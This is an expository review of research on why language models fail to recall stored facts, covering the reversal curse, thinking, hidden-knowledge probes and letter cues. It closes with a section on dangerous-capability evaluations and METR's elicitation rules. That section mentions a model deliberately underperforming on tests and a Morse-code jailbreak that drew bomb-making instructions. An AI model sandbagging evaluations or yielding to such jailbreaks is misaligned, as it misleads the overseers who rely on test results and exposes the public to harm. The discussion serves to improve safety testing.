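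Multiple-choice questions show that a model trained on "A is B" does learn something that helps it with "B is A". When Calderon and colleagues gave models four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the thirteen models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it.

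But the options also supply the names. A model choosing among four bands can start from each band and recall where it first played, which is the direction it learned. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found good evidence that models do this. They trained six models on invented facts, putting the name first for some people and the description first for others, and then asked for the names. When the name had come first, the models gave the right name at most 4% of the time without options, but chose it from four options 65% to 78% of the time. When the description had come first, they gave the right name 85% to 94% of the time without options, but did about as well as chance with four options.

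The second result makes sense if the models start from the names in the options, because for these facts they had never learned to get from a name to a description. It would be hard to explain if options simply made recall easier. When Lin and colleagues told some of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, what they wrote usually began with a name. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but when it was given the four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it.

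A printed telephone directory has the same limitation. Its entries are sorted by name, so checking whether a number belongs to a particular person is easy, but finding the owner of an unfamiliar number means reading the whole book, even though the directory contains the answer.

Studies of how models learn also suggest that training on a fact in one direction doesn't build the index needed to recall it in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training in one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at zero. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the training methods they examined overcame the reversal curse only if the model sometimes had to predict the first item from the second during training. The model's internal states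 for a fact and its reverse still stayed far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that the models in its experiments understood inverse relations, and that training on both orders largely removed the failures.

Success on multiple-choice questions therefore shows that a model has stored the fact and can use it to check an answer, but not that it has stored a way of getting from the Boardwalk to Oasis. If the fact appeared in only one order in its training data, the model probably has not stored one.

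### Why thinking helps

Thinking helped most on the questions that models were least likely to answer correctly without it. For facts that GPT-5 had encoded, thinking raised success by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. If a model can't recall which band played its first show at a given venue, it can use thinking to list bands from Manchester and check where each one first played.

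Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the improvement. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so one is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. Or it might help the model recall a fact it had encoded.

More variety cannot be the main explanation for models trained to think, because thinking also increased the share of questions these models got right nearly every time. Variety may explain the results for the Gemma models, which thought only because the prompt told them to. With thinking, the three larger Gemma models got more questions right occasionally but fewer consistently.

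It is harder to tell whether thinking helps a model recall a fact or infer it. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This gap is consistent with thinking helping recall, but inference could also explain it, because facts that a strong model has not encoded are probably obscure, and the model may have few related facts to reason from. Calderon and colleagues partly concede this, but they prefer recall as the explanation because each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning.

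In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what thinking contributes. They used models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. Even with 100 attempts at each question, the models found more of the answers with thinking than without it, and the difference often grew with the number of attempts.

Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the text it replaced. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence just once helped less, so the improvement did not come only from switching the model into thinking mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler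 made the results worse on the first set. Filler never helped as much as real thinking.

The related facts that the model recalled while thinking also helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got it right when it could think and list the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts it had recalled, removed the statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again named the right king. When the prompt contained meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. Real facts also helped much more than meaningless text in the full experiment.

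In Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, the experimenter supplied the category names, but here the model produced its own cues, so any help must have come from its training or the question. Thinking is therefore a safer way to reveal stored information than a hint from the tester, although the model may still have inferred the answer instead of recalling it. For example, listing nine kings changes the question from who was tenth to who came next.

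The cues can also be false. On the harder set of questions, the final answer was correct 41% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. Models also don't automatically think in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on factual questions when told to think step by step, and that further training could improve their recall.

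### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, and as knowing the fact if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). It will seem unable to recall a third of its facts, even though the passage made no difference. GPT-5's figures of 95% and 62% are uncomfortably close to these.

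The share of encoded facts that a model fails to recall depends on how many questions it has to pass. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If only the direct questions counted, the share it failed to recall would fall from 35% to 17%, which is still about one in six. Unlucky single answers matter less, because each result summarises up to eight answers. The main conclusions of Calderon and colleagues also hold if a pass requires more than 99% of the answers to be correct.

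These numbers also suggest that failures depend more on the question than on the fact. If success on direct questions were independent of success on reverse ones, GPT-5 would pass all four for 61% of the facts, which is close to the actual 65%. A single label such as "recall failure" covers different patterns of failure. Of the encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall, it failed only the reverse questions for about half, only the direct questions for a quarter, and both for a fifth.

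The effect of wording is less clear. Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences. But those tests compared overall results, and a model can pass two wordings at the same rate while failing on different facts. If GPT-5's failures on the two direct wordings were independent, it would pass each for about 91% of the encoded facts and at least one for 99%, leaving almost no gap to explain. If it failed on exactly the same facts in both wordings, it would pass at least one for only 83%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because a model that fails one wording of a question tends to fail the other. A fairer comparison would require one pass out of two, both with the passage and without it.

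The strict standard also makes thinking look more powerful. With thinking, the share of facts that GPT-5 could recall rose from 62% to 84%. If the four results were independent, accuracy on each question would only need to rise from 89% to 96% to produce this gain, though that would still remove more than half of the errors.

The restored passage could also distort the results. It never contains the answer, and the models could not use thinking, but it can narrow the possibilities. A model that reads about a new band in Manchester might guess the Boardwalk without having learned where Oasis first played.

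Gemma 3 1B provides a rough check on guessing, because it was given the same passages and got the answer for only 14.3% of the facts. If *e* is the share of facts that a model has encoded and *g* is the chance of guessing one of the others, the observed share is *e* + (1 − *e*)*g*. If all of Gemma's successes were guesses and GPT-5 guesses equally well, GPT-5's true share would be 94.5% instead of the observed 95.3%. GPT-5 is probably much better at guessing, but even if it could guess half of the facts it had not encoded, its true share would still be 91%. A more direct check would use passages about events that happened after a model's training. Guessing weakens Calderon and colleagues' conclusion much less than the difference between one out of two and four out of four does.

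### Answers that never come out

All of these tests require the model to give or choose an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model can also contain facts that it never expresses. They paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one, and defined the model's knowledge of the fact as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

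The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that the model gives an answer, or that it calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. It can also come from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the score from its internal states ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than every score based on output.

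One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. The model's probabilities of giving each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, its judgements of whether each answer was correct ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

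The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking, for example, 70% of the pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

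On 9% of the questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures put the chance of success on any one attempt below about 0.3%. Someone who saw only the model's answers would reasonably conclude that it had never learned these facts.

### Does the probe find knowledge or add it?

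A probe learns from examples that researchers have labelled as correct or incorrect, so it may contribute information that the model did not have. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different facts, so it could not simply memorise the answers. They also used a linear probe, which limits what it can compute for itself, and found that doubling its training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference.

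They also trained the probe on questions that the model could answer. Each example paired the model's most likely answer, which was correct, with an incorrect answer sampled at a high temperature, so that the probe would learn to distinguish right from wrong answers rather than familiar from unfamiliar questions. This choice also strengthens the finding about answers that never appeared, because a probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers would have ranked them low.

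General shortcuts are harder to exclude. A probe could learn from other questions about manufacturers that a company whose name appears in a product's name usually makes the product. It could then rank Volvo above BMW without any stored fact about buses. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the listed correct answer, but this question stayed in because it contained only "Volvo" and the listed answer was "Volvo Buses". A shortcut like this helps much less with naming someone's husband or wife. Another useful check would be to add incorrect answers that the model had also never given and see how often the probe ranked those first.

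Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that information that seems hidden inside a model can be largely present in the scores it gives to possible answers. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe of the model's internal state scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The model's own score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was higher for the valid one 89% of the time, but "yes" scored higher than "no" for every conclusion. Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four solved examples in the prompt worked about as well.

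A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because moving the cut-off does not change how answers rank. However, Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This makes shortcuts a serious concern for studies of hidden knowledge in general.

A further control is to use a different model's internal states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that used a different model's internal states often did just as well, apparently because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. On questions where the two models differed, probes that used the model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics.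 Some of the signal therefore seems to reflect what a particular model has stored, but much of it does not.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reported that probes trained on one set of trivia questions also worked on two others, which makes it less likely that they relied on shortcuts peculiar to one set. However, a model can carry a signal that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Inside-Out* is stronger evidence that models know the right answer, because its probe had to rank that answer above all the others.

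### If the model cannot use it

Even if the information is in the model and the probe only reads it, people can disagree about whether the model knows the fact. A courier carrying a sealed letter has the information in it but does not know what it says. Millière and Rathkopf's warning also applies, since a model may not use what researchers find in its internal states.

Gekhman and colleagues can point to practical gains from the information, but these gains show only that a larger system containing the model can use it, not that the model itself can. When they used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when they also added the correct answers that the models had never given. In both cases the probe made the choice, and in the second case the researchers supplied some of the answers.

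Chomsky's patient could not use his English either, but it came back without lessons, which was the evidence that he had kept it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may often be like this, and that a suitable prompt or context could bring it out. Researchers could test this by combining the two lines of research. They could take questions that a model never answers correctly in 1,000 attempts and divide them by whether the probe ranks the correct answer first. They could then switch thinking on or restore the source text. If the model now correctly answered 40% of the questions where the probe had ranked the correct answer first, and only 5% of the others, the probe would have found information that the model can use under better conditions. If the model did equally well on both groups, the probe's ranking would be poor evidence that it knew those facts.

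## Giving a language model the first letter or token of the answer

A first letter gives a model much less context to guess from than a whole restored passage does. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used first letters as cues for words that models had repeatedly failed to name from their definitions.

In their clearest example, Qwen2.5-72B had to name the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without input from other countries. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it chose the correct answer, "unilateralism", from four options, whatever order they came in. It also gave that answer in 20 out of 20 attempts when the prompt added that the word begins with "u". It never did so in 20 further attempts without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

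Xia and colleagues collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and reworded them so that a model could not just complete a memorised entry. They tested six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A model failed on a definition if it gave no acceptable answer in 21 attempts, one at temperature 0 and 20 at temperature 1. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English definitions and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder.

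A model may still produce a word after failing to do so 21 times. A word with a 10% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts. Some words would therefore appear if the tester just asked again, and if the tester also gave the first letter, it would seem to have helped. To measure how often retrying alone works, Xia and colleagues ran a plain retry of 20 more attempts with the same prompt. The table shows how often the models produced the word at least once. For Chinese, the cue was the first character.

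| What the model received after failing | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Every model scored higher with the correct cue than with a retry, in both languages. Scores were low with a wrong letter, a condition Freedman and Landauer had also used with people, so not every hint helps. But the low score is weak evidence about memory, because a model that follows instructions will not answer "unilateralism" when told that the word begins with "b". The retry is therefore the better baseline.

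### What the controls exclude

When a definition fits several words, the letter may help only by showing which synonym the tester wants. Xia and colleagues accepted synonyms as correct, but their lists could have missed some. Three people therefore checked 640 English definitions that models had failed on, and a majority judged that 330 of them fit only one word. The correct letter raised success over the retry by 50.5 percentage points on those 330 and by 50.1 points on the other 310. If the letter had helped mainly by showing which synonym was wanted, the gain should have been larger on the ambiguous definitions.

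In the four-option test, a word counted as recognised if the model chose it in at least three of the four orders, and as unrecognised if the model chose it at most once. The models recognised about 11 English words for every unrecognised one. In Chinese the ratio was about 5 to 1. But a model can pass by choosing whichever option fits the definition best, so Xia and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the correct word with a *decoy*, a real word that came close to fitting the definition but was wrong. The models consistently chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. When the correct word was an option, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy.

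The ratios fell further, to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese, when all three wrong options came from words with very similar definitions. They fell to 3.9 to 1 and 1.7 to 1 when four of the models also had to define the word correctly. Easy options had inflated the original ratios, but recognised words still outnumbered unrecognised ones.

Whether a model had recognised a word was also a poor guide to whether it could produce the word from its first letter. Given the correct letter, models produced 63% of the English words they had recognised and 49% of those they had not. Tulving's students, too, could use the right cue to recall words they had failed to recognise on a sheet. A tester who stopped after a model failed the multiple-choice test would often have missed a word that the model could produce from its first letter.

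Xia and colleagues also wrote definitions for invented words and gave models the first letter. If models were building words from the definition and the letter, they should sometimes have produced the invented word. They did so in none of 1,600 English trials and one of 1,596 Chinese trials, so they were probably not building the real words this way either. The result rules out little else, because the prompt asked for a real word, and a model that searched all its stored words would never find an invented one.

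### Retrieving a word or searching for one

Two explanations remain. The definition may have been almost enough for the model to recall the word, and the letter gave the little extra help it needed. Or the model may have searched for a word that fit both the definition and the letter, as people do with crosswords. A solver who cannot get "unilateralism" from the clue alone may get it once there is a U in the first square.

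Either way, the model must have stored the word and something about its meaning, so it did not fail out of complete ignorance. But a search can also find the right word by luck, so under the second explanation the letter raises the guess rate as well as lowering the slip rate.

Decoys help estimate how much a model could achieve by searching for a word that fits both the definition and the letter. In English, models given a decoy's first letter produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of definitions. When given the correct word's first letter for the same definitions, they produced the correct word for 53% to 73%. Some of this gap arises because decoys fit the definitions less well. When Xia and colleagues compared only words that fitted about equally well, the figures were 33% for decoys and 62% for correct words. A model that was only searching should find both about equally often.

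If search alone succeeds 33% of the time, it could account for roughly half of the successes in that comparison. This estimate is very rough because the comparison covers only 44 definitions and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. The correct words may also have appeared more often alongside the definition's words in the training data, which would help both search and retrieval.

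A second test used the number of English words that begin with each letter. If the first letter helps by narrowing a search, a rare letter should help more than a common one. Giving the letter elicited 65% of words in the third with the rarest initials and 56% in the third with the most common. Xia and colleagues treat this small difference as evidence against a pure search, but the evidence is weak because a typical letter in the most common group begins only about three times as many words as one in the rarest group. Any letter, rare or common, rules out most of the English vocabulary.

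Models could also produce many of these words without a hint by reasoning step by step. This raised the share of English words they produced by 31 percentage points over an equal number of plain retries, but the share of Chinese words by only 6 points.

The Chinese results are weaker in other ways too. Given the first character, models produced correct words 32% of the time and equally well-fitting decoys 31% of the time, which is no evidence that they retrieved the words rather than searched for them. The strictest count treated a failed word as recognised only if it passed both stricter recognition tests. By that count, more Chinese words were unrecognised than recognised. However, the Chinese definitions less often picked out a single word, and the word-frequency data came from mainland China while the dictionary was Taiwanese. The difference may be due more to the two sets of definitions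 than to the two languages.

Xia and colleagues think settling the matter would require finding the word in the model's internal states before giving the cue. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for signs of the word in three small models, using descriptions of 200 objects. In the middle layers, a model's state after reading a description was usually closer to its state for the correct name than to its states for ten comparable names. For objects that a model failed to name but whose descriptions it could pick out, this similarity was not significantly lower than for matched objects it named.

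But copying the model's internal states from the description into another prompt raised the probability of the name less for objects the model had failed to name than for those it had named. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name was "reduced but not absent". The comparisons involved only 15 to 34 pairs of objects per model, and another way of reading the states found almost nothing. The results fit the idea that the model was close to recalling the name, but the experiment used no letter cues, so it cannot show that letters work by helping a model recall such names.

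### The first token of a factual answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a similar cue for factual questions. They wrote the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply, rather than adding a hint to the prompt, and let the model continue. They tested 16 models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions.

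The token corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. It made some correct answers wrong, but every model gained at least three correct answers for each one it lost. Accuracy also rose for every model in all seven languages of a multilingual test.

These figures leave out questions whose answer is a single token, which make up about a tenth of the English questions. For these, the cue is the whole answer and the model only has to stop, so a correct answer does not show that the model had stored the fact. (Models sometimes failed even then, for example by turning "Cow" into "Cowpox".) The problem is smaller for longer answers, but the cue can still help a model guess. As Sok and colleagues point out, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact.

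A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 points on average. A plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two models tested, and the neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. So starting the model's reply does not by itself raise accuracy. But these controls do not rule out that the correct first token helps the model guess, because a wrong start makes the correct answer nearly impossible whether or not the model knows it.

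The *crossed-cue test* deals with guessing more directly. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a city, and tried the correct first token of each answer on both questions. If the answers were Paris and London, the model answered each question once starting with "P" and once starting with "L". Each token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that was easy to continue could not favour the correct answers overall. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely first tokens, and compared tokens that the model found about equally probable.

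The four models in this test changed their original answers about as often after a wrong start as after a correct one. But they continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, whereas models that were only following the hint should do so on about 50%. If a model always favours the correct start when it recognises it, and otherwise favours either at random, then it recognised the correct start on about 20% to 33% of these questions. This is clear evidence of some stored knowledge, but guessing could still explain the results on most of the questions.

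Llama 3.1 8B could also answer many of the questions that the token helped with by thinking, without any cue. In 16 attempts, it solved 77% of the errors that the token corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This is not conclusive evidence that the model had stored the facts, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also recovers some facts that models have not encoded.

Finding the correct start by itself is much harder for a model. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each question. At least one answer was correct for 64% of the questions, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among the answers raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. The model could usually tell a correct start from an arbitrary one, but not from the wrong start it already preferred.

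Even with the correct first token, more than half of the errors remained, so a wrong start is only part of the problem. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper with the same main title, reached a similar result by editing models' internal states. They could often read the correct first token inside a model that went on to select another. When they strengthened the model's support for the correct token, most of the models selected it in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

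### Why a letter rarely helped with facts

Xia and colleagues also tried their letter test on 300 facts, and it almost never worked. Across four models, there were 303 cases where a model failed to produce the answer but recognised it. The correct letter recovered 6 of these answers (2%), and a wrong letter recovered 4. This seems to conflict with the results for first tokens, but the tests differed in several ways.

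| | Xia and colleagues, words | Xia and colleagues, facts | Sok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | English dictionary definitions | 120 capitals, 90 chemical elements, 90 products of two-digit numbers | Trivia and search-engine questions |
| What counted as a failure | 21 wrong answers, with the word recognised | 21 wrong answers, with the answer recognised | One wrong answer |
| Cue | First letter | First character | First token, three or four characters on average |
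| How the model received it | As a hint in the prompt | As a hint in the prompt | As the start of its reply |
| Failures corrected | 63% | 2% | 22% to 49% |

The choice of items probably matters most. Each model failed on between 96 and 101 of the 300 facts, whether it had 7 billion parameters or 72 billion. Language models of this size know most capitals and elements, so the 90 products probably made up most of the failures. A first digit is little help with multiplication, because someone who knows that 37 × 48 begins with 1 still has to calculate 1,776. Xia and colleagues themselves argue that a cue should not work on answers that a model can calculate. So if most of the failures were products, the 2% is very weak evidence about stored facts such as the capital of Mongolia.

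Even single-character first tokens improved accuracy for every model, though less than longer ones did. Sok and colleagues tested single letters on Llama 3.1 8B by restricting its first token to those starting with the correct letter. The share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one rose from 50% to 60.5%, while giving the full first token raised it to 64.9%. The letter therefore provided about 70% of the token's benefit, which is good evidence that letters can help with ordinary facts. These figures include single-token answers, so they overstate both effects somewhat.

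How the model receives the letter can matter a lot. When Sok and colleagues wrote the bare letter at the start of the reply, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. A name like "George" normally begins with a longer token than "G", so a lone "G" pushed the model towards names that begin with that token. In one case it answered "Gore Vidal" instead of "George Carlin". Putting the hint in the prompt avoids this problem. This worked well for English words, so the form of the hint is unlikely to explain the failure on facts.

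The two papers also set different standards for failure. A second attempt would have corrected some of the errors that a first token corrected, while allowing 21 attempts removes most such cases. This could explain part of the difference between the papers, but not the difference between words and facts that Xia and colleagues found, because they used the same standard for both. A direct comparison would use their prompts on the trivia questions, with 21 attempts and a plain retry.

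### What models report about their own failures

In the "unilateralism" example, the prompt also let Qwen2.5-72B report that the word was on the tip of its tongue, but the model answered "isolationism" again. When the tester rejected that answer and offered the same options, the model replied that it did not know the word, although it produced the word every time it was given the first letter.

In the four models that Xia and colleagues tested this way, tip-of-the-tongue reports did not distinguish words the model recognised from words it did not. The odds of such a report were 1.06 times as high for recognised words (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means no difference. The frequency of these reports depended mostly on the model's developer. In a wider test of 14 models on the 1,503 English definitions, Gemma 3 27B reported the state 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times, though the number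 of failed words that models recognised varied only fourfold.

Signals computed from the models did predict whether they would fail to name a word. A signal's score is how often it rates a word the model failed to name as riskier than one it named, and chance is 50%. The variety of a model's 20 answers scored 73% to 81%, the probability it gave to its own answer being correct scored 72% to 84%, and a probe of its internal states scored 58% to 72%. The confidence the model wrote down as a number from 0 to 100 scored only 50% to 59%, even with instructions to use the whole scale.

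None of these signals reliably predicted whether the model would recognise a word it had failed on. Each model failed to recognise only 18 to 41 English words, so the test could have missed a moderate signal. The successful predictions don't show that models monitor their own memories, because the failure rate of the other five models on the same word was a better predictor, scoring 86% to 93%. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues had found much the same with people's feeling of knowing.

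Learning new facts can also make a model worse at judging what it can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer each question and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Scored in the same way, these judgements ranged from 52% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 82% for the largest. Training on new facts improved the answers of all seven models but made the judgements of six of them worse. In the most extreme case, a 3-billion-parameter model's correct answers rose from 39% to 51%, while its judgement score dropped from 74% to 52%. Training it to judge whether it could answer then raised that score to 79%, and the model kept nearly all of the improvement in its answers.

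## Safety tests in which failure is the reassuring result

Nobody comes to harm when a model fails to name "unilateralism". But AI developers also test whether their models can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out long harmful projects alone. A failure on these tests can persuade a developer to release a model without extra safeguards. The argument has four steps:

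1. The model failed the tests for the dangerous task.
2. If it could do the task, it would have passed at least one of them.
3. So it cannot do the task.
4. A model that cannot do the task needs no safeguard against it.

The second step is false if the testers missed a working elicitation method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. Testers could have collected many refusals in plain English and still had little evidence about Morse code. The document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability.

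Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can do a dangerous task, and that no model passes the tests by luck. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 1%. But if the testers missed a good method, and a capable model would fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 13%. A developer who assumed the 5% rate would then underestimate the risk about tenfold.

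*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without details of the elicitation, a claim about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Gwern Branwen's principle that sampling can prove presence but not absence is a problem for developers who want to prove absence. But a developer only needs to show that nobody likely to get access to the model could make it do the task before the next round of tests. Testers can gather evidence for this, provided they know who those people are and what they could try.

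### What evaluators try

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines on elicitation in March 2024. METR (2024) recommends first training the model to follow instructions and use tools, then letting it write out its thinking, use a command line and manage long tasks. Testers improve this set-up on one group of tasks and measure the model on another, to avoid merely tuning the set-up to the test questions. METR (2024) also published an example protocol, which gives the model a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task.

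Testers then read the failed attempts and sort them into three groups:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds. Testers repair these and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to remove them on the practice tasks, but let them stand on the final test.
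- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on one task and hurts on others. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers can repair these failures, or treat any that survive their practice work as real.

A spurious failure is a slip whose cause the testers have found. To keep testers from overusing the label, METR says that an attentive person without expertise should be able to spot and correct such a failure, and that it should recur in the same direction. Because a developer may want its model to fail, decisions about which attempts to exclude must not lower the total score. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so.

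These are sensible rules, but METR had not yet used them in a full evaluation and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It estimated that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It also warned that sorting failures wrongly could bias the result in either direction.

Extra attempts are the simplest form of elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a practice of making six attempts at each task. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, all six attempts will fail 89% of the time. A user who makes 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough if the user can easily recognise it. By the exact version of the rule of three, six failures out of six are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

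Extra attempts help more with some tasks than with others. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help most with the mixed third. For tasks the model always fails, testers have more reason to change the tools, the prompt or the model itself.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, also covers elicitation. The chapter is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. Developers who sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of missing abilities. Their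 methods must match both the model's expected use and the resources of people who might misuse it. Examples include prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) and more computation during the test.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Developers may still show compliance in ways other than following the Code. One of the Code's recitals accepts a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A tester who has not tried the better methods will find it hard to show that a less advanced one meets this condition.

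### From a score to a conclusion

METR's main score is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR's 2024 protocol suggested that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe by acting autonomously. Under that protocol, if the 95% confidence interval for a model's horizon includes the one-hour threshold, the evaluator has to run more tests or treat the model as above it.

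| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Conclusion with a one-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Treat as above, or test more |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Above |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Above |

This is only a rough application, because the protocol calculated horizons differently. It divided tasks into seven levels, with tasks at each level four times as long as those at the level before, and added up the success rates for the levels to get a total *L*. The horizon in hours is 4ᴸ/60. A model that scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and nothing on the last two has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

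If a model's horizon is above one hour, the developer needs another argument that the model is safe. The result does not show that the model is dangerous, since METR called the threshold very conservative. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 used OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions as well as the score, and these answers increased METR's confidence that the measured abilities were not misleading. A model might also underperform on purpose, but METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5.

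A higher threshold requires harder tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a developer had decided that a model becomes dangerous at 40 hours, a working week. The estimate is less than a third of that, but the interval extends well past it, so under METR's rule the developer could not conclude that the model was safe. Repeating the same tasks would not narrow the interval much, because it is so wide as a result of the model already being able to do most of the tasks and few of them being long. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

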